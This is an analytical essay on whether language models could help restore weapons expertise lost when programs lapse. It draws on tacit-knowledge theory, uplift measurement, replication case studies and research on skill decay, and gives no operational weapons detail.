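# Could language models restore weapons expertise that has been lost through disuse?

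## The question and the ideas it rests on

Making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon takes materials, equipment and written information. It also takes people who have learned the work by practice, and much of what they know is never written down. Since at least the 1990s, sociologists of science have argued that this know-how is a real barrier to acquiring weapons, and that a state that stops making them will gradually lose it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reopened the question because users can get technical advice from them in conversation, somewhat as they would from an experienced colleague.

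Suppose a government closed a weapons program thirty years ago. The reports, drawings and test results survive in an archive. The staff have retired, died or gone into other work, and the old suppliers have found other customers. A later government wants to build the weapons again and has a capable language model that can process the whole archive. How much of the lost expertise could the model restore?

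### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, numbers or diagrams and pass on without personal contact. For example, anyone who can read a railway timetable can learn everything in it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People normally gain it through practice. Weapons scholars take this distinction mainly from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Their everyday example, from a newspaper article titled *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it but few can explain how, and parents don't teach it by giving a child a list of instructions.

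Their formal definition, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made explicit. Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it, such as which oven in a restaurant kitchen runs hot. The words in brackets allow for knowledge that may be impossible to write down, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A language model seems much more likely to help restore the first kind than the second, and people who disagree about AI and weapons often have different examples in mind.

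In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programs at George Mason University, accepts that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words. But she objects to analysts who treat all of it as a stock of laboratory tips that a better tool could capture. She argues that some of it is unconscious even in the person who has it, and some belongs to a team, so no single member fully holds it.

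### What a language model learns from

Most of what goes into a language model is explicit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model with further examples from chosen fields and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, come from checking whether the answer is correct.

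In the cycling example, the training data might include manuals, coaching videos and years of forum posts by adults struggling to learn. The model could then give a beginner useful advice that many good cyclists would never think to give, such as to look ahead instead of down at the front wheel. The beginner would still have to learn to balance by practising on a bicycle.

A language model is more than a big library, though. Reinforcement learning gives it a kind of practice, since it improves through its own attempts. This works best where attempts are quick and easy to grade, which is true of computer programs but seldom of work with the hands. A model in use can also draw on documents that were not in its training data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the expertise needed to make a nuclear weapon is classified. A public model has therefore probably not learned from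 a closed program's files, but the government with the archive can supply them.

### Uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with AI over the same person's performance with other resources, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is how well people do with the model and H is how well they do with conventional tools such as web search. Suppose 40 out of 100 people manage to mend a dripping tap with a search engine, and 60 out of a similar 100 manage it with a chatbot. Then U is 60/40, or 1.5. If nobody succeeds with the search engine and a few do with the chatbot, H is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning, because the model has made a task possible for people who could not otherwise do it. They also recommend testing the model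 on its own. Without that test, researchers cannot tell whether people worked with the model or just copied its answer.

The definition refers to "the same person", but nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, so trials randomly assign people to groups and compare the groups. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute to harmful use by bad actors, and OpenAI to improvement from one model version to the next.

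Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. For help to novices, OpenAI compares a model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A large gain over the tools of 2021 might be a modest one over what anyone can find online now, so an uplift figure means little without knowing what the comparison group had.

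### Recovery, reinvention and substitution

"Restoring expertise" can mean several things, and a model might be good at one and useless at another. For example, a bakery known for a particular loaf might close, and years later the baker's niece might want to sell that loaf again.

She might work from the old notebook, a loaf left in the freezer and whatever the retired baker remembers. This is recovery, which means getting back a lapsed program's know-how from its records, products or former staff. If those aren't enough, she can keep baking until she has a loaf just as good. This is reinvention, which means building equivalent know-how anew by trial and error. Or she can buy a bread machine. This is substitution, which means reaching the same end without the lost skill.

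In recovery, a model could search and cross-reference an archive that no living person has read in full, but it could not retrieve what was never written down. In reinvention, it could suggest why an attempt went wrong and so perhaps reduce the number of attempts, and the people who did the work would gain a new skill. Substitution does not require the old skill. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, which once depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done with a machine that laboratories buy. If AI cannot bring back lost tacit knowledge, recovery would therefore be incomplete, but reinvention and substitution would still be possible.

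### Who is asking

Only a state that once had a program has anything to restore. It may still have archives, surviving products and access to some of the people involved. Even so, Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warned that a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence" what it used to do. Ford was writing about "virtual deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could still deter one another by their ability to rebuild.

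A state that never had a weapons program must reinvent the expertise, even when it has someone else's documents. Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, but that they seem to have sped up Pakistan's work very little because its own people still had to learn how to build a bomb.

A nonstate group, such as a terrorist organisation, usually lacks both the institutions and the experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that most covert programs start with little or no relevant expertise, and that the need to avoid detection pushes them to manage people in ways that hinder learning. Commentators who say that AI would "restore" expertise to such a group mean that it would provide expertise the group never had.

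These differences affect what counts as evidence. A trial that compares novices using a chatbot with novices using web search is fairly directly relevant to the nonstate group, but much less relevant to the government with the archive. A fair test for that government would compare two teams that both have the files and the veterans, only one of which has the model.

### The sceptical argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi make the first half of the case against restoration, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies it to AI. In the combined argument below, "decay" means the loss of know-how when practice stops, as people forget or leave, teams break up and suppliers are lost.

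1. Working weapons need tacit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge decays without practice.
3. The surviving records do not contain it.
4. A model can supply only what records contain or imply.
5. So a model cannot restore the expertise.

The most direct objection is to premise 1. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, say that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" a need for tacit knowledge, and they cite people without formal expertise who completed complex technical tasks. They also reject part of premise 3, arguing that text can convey much of what success requires.

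Dennis weakens premise 1 without rejecting it. He thinks a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower". If he is right, "need" in premise 1 means "need in order to finish soon", and a model could matter a great deal by saving time, even if it restored no lost expertise.

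Premise 2 conflicts with the common saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Foreign Policy In Focus cites the writer Jonathan Schell for a version of it, that the world cannot erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. "Knowledge" here could mean textbook physics or practical skill. Textbook physics will survive, as MacKenzie and Spinardi agree, but that counts against their argument only if textbook physics is enough to make a weapon, which is an objection to premise 1. To deny premise 2 itself, a critic has to show that the skill lasts, for instance because civilian industries keep using something close to it.

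Only premise 4 depends on what AI can do, and the developers' own rules leave it in doubt. OpenAI's middle risk tier describes a model whose help resembles direct contact with a subject expert, which a non-specialist could hardly get from the open internet or manuals. The tier would have little purpose if OpenAI were sure that no model could give such help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a model's instructions, however detailed, are still explicit knowledge, and that a user without grounding in the field cannot tell good instructions from bad. Her reply seems strong when a model gives directions only once, but less obviously so when the user can keep reporting what went wrong and getting new advice, which is part of what a human teacher provides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already lists troubleshooting laboratory work among the ways leading systems help scientists.

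The argument also has a gap, even if every premise is true. Premise 3 concerns what the records contain, while premise 4 allows the model whatever they contain or imply. The conclusion follows only if the records don't imply the missing knowledge either. If the baker's notebook records flat loaves every January, someone who knows bread will guess that the kitchen was cold, even though the notebook doesn't mention it. A model with broad knowledge of neighbouring fields might make many such guesses from an archive. How many would be right, and how many the staff would have to test to find out, is a factual question that a definition of "tacit" can't settle.

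### Who relies on the answer

The answer matters to advocates of irreversible nuclear disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the goal as "unmaking" the whole weapons complex and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of this. If a model could restore that knowledge with little effort, disarmament would be easier to undo than his account supposes. Supporters of virtual deterrence would presumably welcome the same finding.

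Dennis argues that the months or years a weapons program spends acquiring tacit knowledge give other governments time to stop it through diplomacy and economic pressure. If AI shortens that period, intelligence analysts who still assume the old delays will give warning too late. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Dennis thinks that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War because they did not understand how skilled its people were.

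AI developers have written assumptions about expertise into their safety rules. One threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns models that could replace "scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. That wording implies something close to premise 1 and leaves premise 4 open. In March 2025, Anthropic had also added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs, according to the policy's published change history.

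Such wording changes often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, the companion to its governance framework, after a model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for studies that measure uplift directly and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. This research will be especially hard to do for nuclear weapons. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly around biological and chemical threats, and it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

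## Kinds of tacit knowledge and the evidence from failed replications

The sceptical argument depends on the claims that working weapons require know-how and that the surviving records leave it out. Governments keep much of the direct evidence secret, but civilian science is easier to study because sociologists can visit laboratories and find out who got an experiment to work and what help they had.

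### From Polanyi to Collins

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who had emigrated to Britain. He summarized it in a line that Dennis quotes, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had a political reason for liking the idea. He feared that states would take control of science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done, and in 1940 he helped to form a society to defend scientific freedom. Tacit knowledge supported his case because, if research depends on knowledge so personal that no ministry could possess it, only scientists are fit to run it.

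The sociologist Harry Collins reached the theory of tacit knowledge independently of Polanyi, which matters because a reader might be suspicious of a theory that suited Polanyi so well. Collins studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, and he thought this was more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

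Polanyi was mostly interested in what an individual scientist knows, while Collins is interested in how knowledge passes between people and groups. A government with an archive and no staff faces the problem Collins studies.

### Three types

After decades of writing about tacit knowledge as one thing, Collins divided it into three types, according to why nobody has written the knowledge down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, for what Collins calls "no deep reason". An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a learner needs to hear, as when a host gives a guest the door code but forgets to say that the door sticks. Text could convey all of this. Collins says people can easily make it explicit "at least a bit at a time", presumably because nobody can list in advance everything a stranger might not know.

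Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the trained body and senses, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle make this knowledge explicit too. Scientists could describe the mechanics of balance, and engineers could use the description to build a machine that rides. A human learner couldn't use it, because people can't apply equations fast enough to stay upright. In his summaries for Cardiff University's *Publications* page, Collins attributes this to the limits of the human body and brain, which he says have no bearing on whether a machine could have the skill. Text could therefore convey somatic knowledge to an engineer without giving a beginner the skill.

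Collective tacit knowledge is know-how that belongs to a team or community and that no single member fully holds. People acquire it by taking part. Speaking a language well requires it, for example, because usage keeps changing and no grammar book can settle what will sound rude next year. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society rather than in individuals. Collins believes that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may one day find a way. On his view, text can't convey it. Collins and Thorne have since taken up the question for language models.

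Most real work mixes all three. Collins and Rodrigo Ribeiro tested the claim that a home bread machine had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. They analysed how people made bread with and without the machine, and concluded that it copied only a few of the baker's actions and its users supplied the rest. For example, somebody still has to judge whether a loaf is good enough, which Collins counts as collective knowledge.

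The types of tacit knowledge also feel the same to a person who lacks them, because in each case the learner is stuck until somebody who knows comes to help. This matters for lost expertise because an expert's visit can supply a missing fact or a missing skill, and an observer may not be able to tell which. Fuller records or a very good guesser could restore what a lapsed program has lost if most of it is relational knowledge, but probably not if most of it is collective.

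### Who holds the knowledge

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into personal, communal and organisational "reservoirs", each with something the others lack. Personal knowledge is the expertise an individual builds over years of practice. Communal knowledge is what a team creates by working together, and it exceeds the sum of what the members know. Organisational knowledge consists of an institution's habits of work and reasoning, including the arrangements that help people learn from one another or prevent it.

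A hospital has all of these kinds of tacit knowledge. A nurse may have a knack for finding a vein. A surgical team that has worked together for years may hardly need to speak during an operation. Staff may have a habit of discussing mistakes openly, so that new colleagues learn quickly. Rehiring one retired nurse would recover the knack, but not the teamwork or the habit.

The sociologist Benjamin Sims adds transactional knowledge, the know-how that lets different specialists work together. For example, an architect who has often worked with structural engineers knows which changes to a drawing the engineers need to hear about immediately and which can wait. This kind of knowledge could disappear even if every specialty survived, so a government might rehire excellent people who had worked in different places and find that none of them knew what the others needed.

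Communal and transactional knowledge both resemble Collins's collective type, but on a much smaller scale. A language with millions of speakers survives when one group stops using it, but a team of forty people can easily break up. A lapsed weapons program would have lost its teams even though the society around it carried on.

### How researchers detect it

Researchers have to infer what experts know but can't put into words, and they have two main ways of doing so.

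One way is to watch experts use their judgement. Collins and two co-authors observed a veterinary surgeon who was trying to remove a ferret's uterus and couldn't find it. The surgeon repeated the search six times and then closed the wound. Presumably no manual specified that number, yet the surgeon could tell a novice that about half a dozen searches are enough. Collins calls this a "second order measure of skill", meaning a guide to how much effort a task deserves rather than how to do it.

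Watching experts shows that they have judgement, but not that the job requires it, since a clumsy beginner might get there by searching twenty times. Studying replication attempts is better in this respect because it looks at who succeeds. *Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) defines replication as independently repeating a study's method and getting the same results. If people who have only the written method keep failing, and people who have spent time with a successful team succeed, the contact probably gave them something the writing did not.

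The early history of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, fits this pattern. The Berkeley group that invented it published many papers, but according to Dennis, builders elsewhere often couldn't make one work without somebody from Berkeley. When Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, decided to build one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work.

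### The laser

Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. It was cheap by the standards of physics, and someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

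Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded in building the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build it had visited or telephoned one that already had it working, or had taken part in a staff exchange. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

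Much of the knowledge that laser builders lacked was ordinary information rather than a bodily skill like cycling. Scientists had written the early articles mainly to claim priority. Some who received visitors answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask didn't learn what they needed. A source laboratory also gave the impression that one component had to be made very precisely. One laboratory trying to copy the laser couldn't do this, while two others made rough versions that worked well. Collins thought that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000, and a single sentence saying that a rough component would work would have been enough.

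Sometimes the source laboratory didn't know what mattered either. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes someone building a laser from only a circuit diagram, which shows which parts connect but not where to put them. The builder would naturally put a heavy part on the bench, and the laser would fail because the part had to go somewhere else. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have copied the arrangement without thinking about it.

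Collins now says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. Even in 1974 he didn't claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. He noted that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, which suggests that good physicists could reinvent at least some of the work.

The case is harder to interpret because Bob Harrison, who wrote it up with Collins in 1975, later had enormous difficulty building a second laser, even though one he had built himself was working on the other side of the room. Lack of contact with an expert can't explain this, since Harrison was an expert himself. Perhaps he had done something right the first time without noticing it. Or perhaps the lasers were unreliable, as one scientist told Collins that the big ones worked about one day in five. If so, some of the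 failed copies may have been bad luck, and trying repeatedly would have helped as much as visiting an expert.

### The sapphire measurements

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a measurement that Western laboratories took about 20 years to reproduce. The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. A team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, which interested physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match the figure, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

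In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. In the summer of 1999, Checkhov came back and worked with the Glasgow team for another week, some 90 hours in all, and they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

Some of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists was hard to put into words. The sapphire hung in a loop of thread, and the thread needed a little grease. The Russians had mentioned fat in their book, but there are no words for exactly how much to use. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried this too, but it worked only for those with the right kind of skin.

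Other lessons were easy to state once somebody had noticed them. The Glasgow team used to accept a value after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed one. Collins suggests that scientists could publish this sort of information by reporting how many attempts their first success took and how many they need now. The Russians' book recorded another of Checkhov's choices in a diagram, but readers didn't know to take it literally and could easily have mistaken it for a rough sketch.

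Skill seems to explain the delay better than crystal quality does. Western physicists had wondered whether the Russians had better crystals, but Collins has good evidence against this. The Glasgow team got a similar result from American sapphire, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

But an observer can easily mistake missing information for missing skill. After his 1998 visit, Checkhov left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow and said that it was a good one. The team spent three weeks on it, tried 20 different arrangements and got no higher than about 20 million. When they told Checkhov, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the piece had never been as good as he had said. Anyone who had stopped watching before then would have taken the three weeks of failure as evidence that the team lacked skill, when the cause was the crystal.

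Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only "some" of the delay, and he attributes the eventual success partly to trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian result, although they hadn't seen a high value there, so they kept trying when they might have given up. A government restarting a lapsed program would have this advantage from the beginning, since it would know that the program had once worked. Replication was also possible without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication that used a different kind of support for the crystal.

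### Evidence from cancer biology

Two cases picked by a sociologist interested in tacit knowledge can't show how common the problem is, and Collins says the laser was probably an unusually suitable example. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology covers far more experiments, and its organisers set out to check published findings, not to study tacit knowledge.

From 2013 to 2020 the project tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but completed only 50, from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). The 26% completion rate includes experiments whose results disagreed with the original ones. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) separately analyses whether the results agreed.

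None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. The team needed only a few clarifications for 9% of the experiments, "some" for 40%, and moderate, strong or extreme clarification for the other 51%. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they were no help at all or didn't reply.

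This strongly supports the claim that written records leave out what a competent stranger needs, but it is much weaker support for the claim that nobody could write it down. Most of the missing details that Errington and colleagues list are relational gaps, such as catalogue numbers, quantities and dates, which someone could have typed into the paper in a minute. These gaps would still be serious for a lapsed program, because retired or dead staff are in the same position as the authors who never replied. But journals limit the length of articles, and a program's internal files might well contain the catalogue numbers.

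Other scientists had reviewed the protocols, but 67% of the protocols still needed changes once work began, and the team could carry out only 41% of those changes. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the 11 papers for which the team registered a plan but didn't finish all the work. For four, the team started experiments but stopped before getting any outcome. For another five, it finished some experiments but not others, because of "mundane technical" problems or unexpected difficulties with the method.

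Experts can have the same trouble with each other. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014) describes how Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley and a group in Boston used the same protocol to sort cells from the same breast tissue by type, but could not get their data to match. They spent a year breaking down every aspect of the process. Both groups were already experienced, so bringing in an expert wouldn't have helped. Each presumably had habits that it had never thought worth mentioning.

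Laboratories that measure how long worms live had similar trouble, but eventually almost eliminated the systematic differences between them. This took more than a year of pilot experiments and discussion of methods "in excruciating detail", according to the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*. So knowledge that can be written down may still take skilled people a year to find. The worm researchers could also question one another, while someone working from an archive could run new experiments but might have nobody left to question.

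### What else could explain a failure

A failed replication doesn't show why it failed. The replicators may lack a skill, but the original result may also be false, the report may be careless, or the materials may differ. Scientists have strong feelings about which to assume. Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*, says that other people have always repeated her laboratory's results, given time and careful attention to conditions, and she worries that hasty, failed replications will damage the reputations of careful scientists. Timothy Errington, who led the cancer project's two main papers, accepts that technical problems may have hampered some of its replications, and told Science News that this is useful to know in itself.

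Such arguments can go on indefinitely because of what Collins calls the experimenters' regress. People normally judge whether an experiment was done properly by whether it gave the right result. If they disagree about what the right result is, they can't use that test. Believers can always blame a failed replication on clumsy work, while doubters take it as a sign that there was nothing to find. This problem rarely arises with lasers, since anyone can see whether a laser works.

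In other cases too, the rival explanations predict different results, so a researcher could in principle tell them apart by supplying one kind of help at a time. The table shows what should happen if a failure has only one cause.

| Cause of the failure | Send fuller instructions | Send the original materials | Send an experienced person without materials | Original team repeats it without knowing which result to expect |
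|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless report | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Different materials | Fails | Works | Probably fails | Works |
| Missing skill | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| False original result | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Tacit knowledge that text can't convey is the best explanation only when instructions and materials aren't enough but an experienced person's help is. None of the studies above tested this cleanly. Checkhov brought thread and sapphire to Glasgow along with his experience. The cancer project requested information and materials by correspondence, so it can't show what a visit would have added. In the laser study, visitors picked up secrets and forgotten details as well as skills.

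Olena's *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed* describes a study in which five groups tested cancer drugs on cultured cells and got different results, even though they had shared their protocols, reagents and cell lines. This sharing makes careless reporting and different materials less likely explanations. But the researchers then identified technical variables that could explain the differences, and a better protocol might specify those.

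The most relevant test for language models would add a column to the table for sending an adviser who has read everything but has no hands-on experience. The two go-betweens in the laser study were roughly in this position, and the people they advised failed. But Collins heard about both cases second-hand and mentions them in a footnote, so they do little more than justify running the test properly.

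### Weeks or years

Suppose that a failure really does come from missing skill. It still matters how long the skill takes to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, raised this objection in October 2026 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette, the tool that biologists use to measure small amounts of liquid, to the judgement of a senior scientist. Lumping these together, they say, makes the barrier look higher than it is. They propose a spectrum instead:

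| Laboratory skill | Time to learn, by SecureBio's estimate |
|---|---|
| Single manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The order seems right and fits the replication studies quite well. The physicists in Glasgow and the biologists in Berkeley could already do everything in the top half of the table, but were held up by things in the bottom half.

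The times are less certain because Jia and colleagues base them on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a measurement. They also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it in weeks or by themselves, since a degree takes years and students have teachers.

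Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, by contrast, argues that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, and she objects to treating it as a stock of tips. SecureBio's table would probably not satisfy her, because every row describes something one person can learn at a bench, rather than knowledge held by a team or an organisation. Jia and colleagues mention communal knowledge but say it can in principle come under the other types. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley denies this, citing Soviet production sites that had extensive instructions and still needed help from the original staff.

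Both sides therefore agree that the term covers very different things, but they disagree about whether a team's know-how is anything more than the skills of its members. To help settle this, researchers could give a job that an established team does routinely to a group of individually competent people who have never met, and measure how long they take to catch up. A list of individual skills would be a good enough guide if they caught up within a few weeks, but it would leave out the most important part if they took years.

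The answer probably depends on the size of the job. One person following a short procedure may need no team knowledge, and SecureBio's question about which skills the task requires seems right for that case. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point seems more important for the government with the archive, which can hire people who already know how to use a pipette but would have to rebuild the organisation around them.

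## How know-how is lost when practice stops

How hard it is to rebuild a lapsed program's organisation depends on which parts have been lost and how quickly. There are at least four kinds of loss, and an orchestra that stops giving concerts could suffer all of them. A violinist who no longer practises gets rusty. The principal cellist retires and later dies. The other players find jobs elsewhere and still play well, but no longer with the colleagues whose timing they had learned to anticipate. The owners sell the hall, the local instrument repairer closes, and somebody throws away the conductor's marked scores.

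Retraining helps with some of these losses much more than with others:

| Kind of loss | Can retraining reverse it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forgetting | Mostly, if the person is available and can practise | Notes and refresher courses |
| Departure or death | No, though a successor can learn the job | Rehiring, while the person is alive and willing |
| Break-up of a team | Only partly, since the members also have to work together again | Reuniting the old members |
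| Loss of suppliers, equipment and records | No | Money, new suppliers, surviving copies |

Retraining a veteran is a form of recovery. Training a newcomer when nobody is left to teach the job is much closer to reinvention.

### Individual forgetting

Psychologists usually study forgetting by training people to do a task, testing them, leaving a gap without practice and testing them again. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 such results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more, according to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023). Losing one standard deviation would take an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group. But about half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps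 of more than a year.

A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measured accuracy, 13 months if it measured speed, and 11 months if it measured both. However, in Tatel's dissertation, which analyses nearly the same data, the monthly rates of loss for accuracy and speed were not statistically different, so rusty workers may not become careless before they become slow. People can also trade speed for accuracy by slowing down to avoid mistakes.

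Results vary widely around these averages. After allowing for the length of the gap, Tatel attributes 83% of the remaining variation in the accuracy results to real differences between studies rather than chance. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an analysis of 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. The loss was greatest for tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical work. It was least for physical tasks that needed little thought, but most jobs in a technical program are not much like those.

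These figures are all weak evidence about a thirty-year gap. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's database, only 14 were longer than a year, and the main calculations left out the two longest, of five and ten years. The participants had often just learned their task, whereas a retired specialist might have practised theirs for decades. How much a person learned is one of the main influences on how much they forget, so the specialist may well keep more.

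Relearning is also usually faster than learning. Tatel describes an early experimenter who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained over 11 days. Another tested how quickly he could relearn typing after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people performed worse after the gap but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

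Better evidence from real work comes from American military doctors, whose deployments interrupt their normal practice. The military assigns deployments almost at random, so weaker doctors were probably not sent away more often. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, found that readmission rates were 48% higher in the first two months after a surgeon returned. Surgeons regained their usual performance within six months of resuming practice. Obstetricians took longer to readjust. They performed caesarean sections at higher rates for up to nine months, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgement.

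This is encouraging for efforts to bring back veterans, but the surgeons returned to working hospitals, where colleagues had kept operating. A specialist from a closed program would return to an organisation where everybody was out of practice, if it still existed.

### The standard model

Economists who study whole organisations treat experience as a stock that leaks, like water in a bath with a loose plug. New production tops it up:

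K(t) = d × K(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, counted in units of output. The number d is the share of last month's stock that the organisation retains, and q(t) is what it produces this month. If d is 1, nothing leaks and K is simply everything the organisation has ever made. A second equation links experience to cost:

unit cost is proportional to K(t)^(−b)

The larger b is, the more an organisation saves by gaining experience.

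Suppose a factory builds four airliners a month, with d = 0.96 and b = 0.32. At this value of b, doubling the stock of experience cuts the cost of each aircraft by about 20%. The stock will settle at 100, where the four new aircraft each month replace the 4% that is lost.

If the factory stops production, it retains 0.96^n of its stock of experience after n months, which is about 61% after one year and 9% after five. Unit cost rises by a factor of 0.61^(−0.32), or about 1.17, after the first year. After five years, the model predicts that the next aircraft will cost only about 2.2 times as much as before, even though the factory has lost more than nine-tenths of its experience.

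The same equations describe a restart. If the factory goes back to four aircraft a month after the five-year halt, its stock climbs from 9 to about 44 in the first year and 66 in the second. Unit cost falls to about 1.3 times the old level after one year and 1.14 times after two. This assumes the factory can return to full production immediately, which would be very optimistic after such a long halt.

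### Shipyards and aircraft factories

The numbers depend heavily on d. The classic estimate comes from a 1990 study of the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple related each yard's monthly output to its workforce, equipment and past production, and found that recent production counted for much more than old production. They estimated d at about 0.75, which would leave only about 3% of a yard's experience after a year without work.

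Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the same case, using more detailed data from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will need more hours per ship, and an analyst who just counts ships could mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting than the earlier estimates, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

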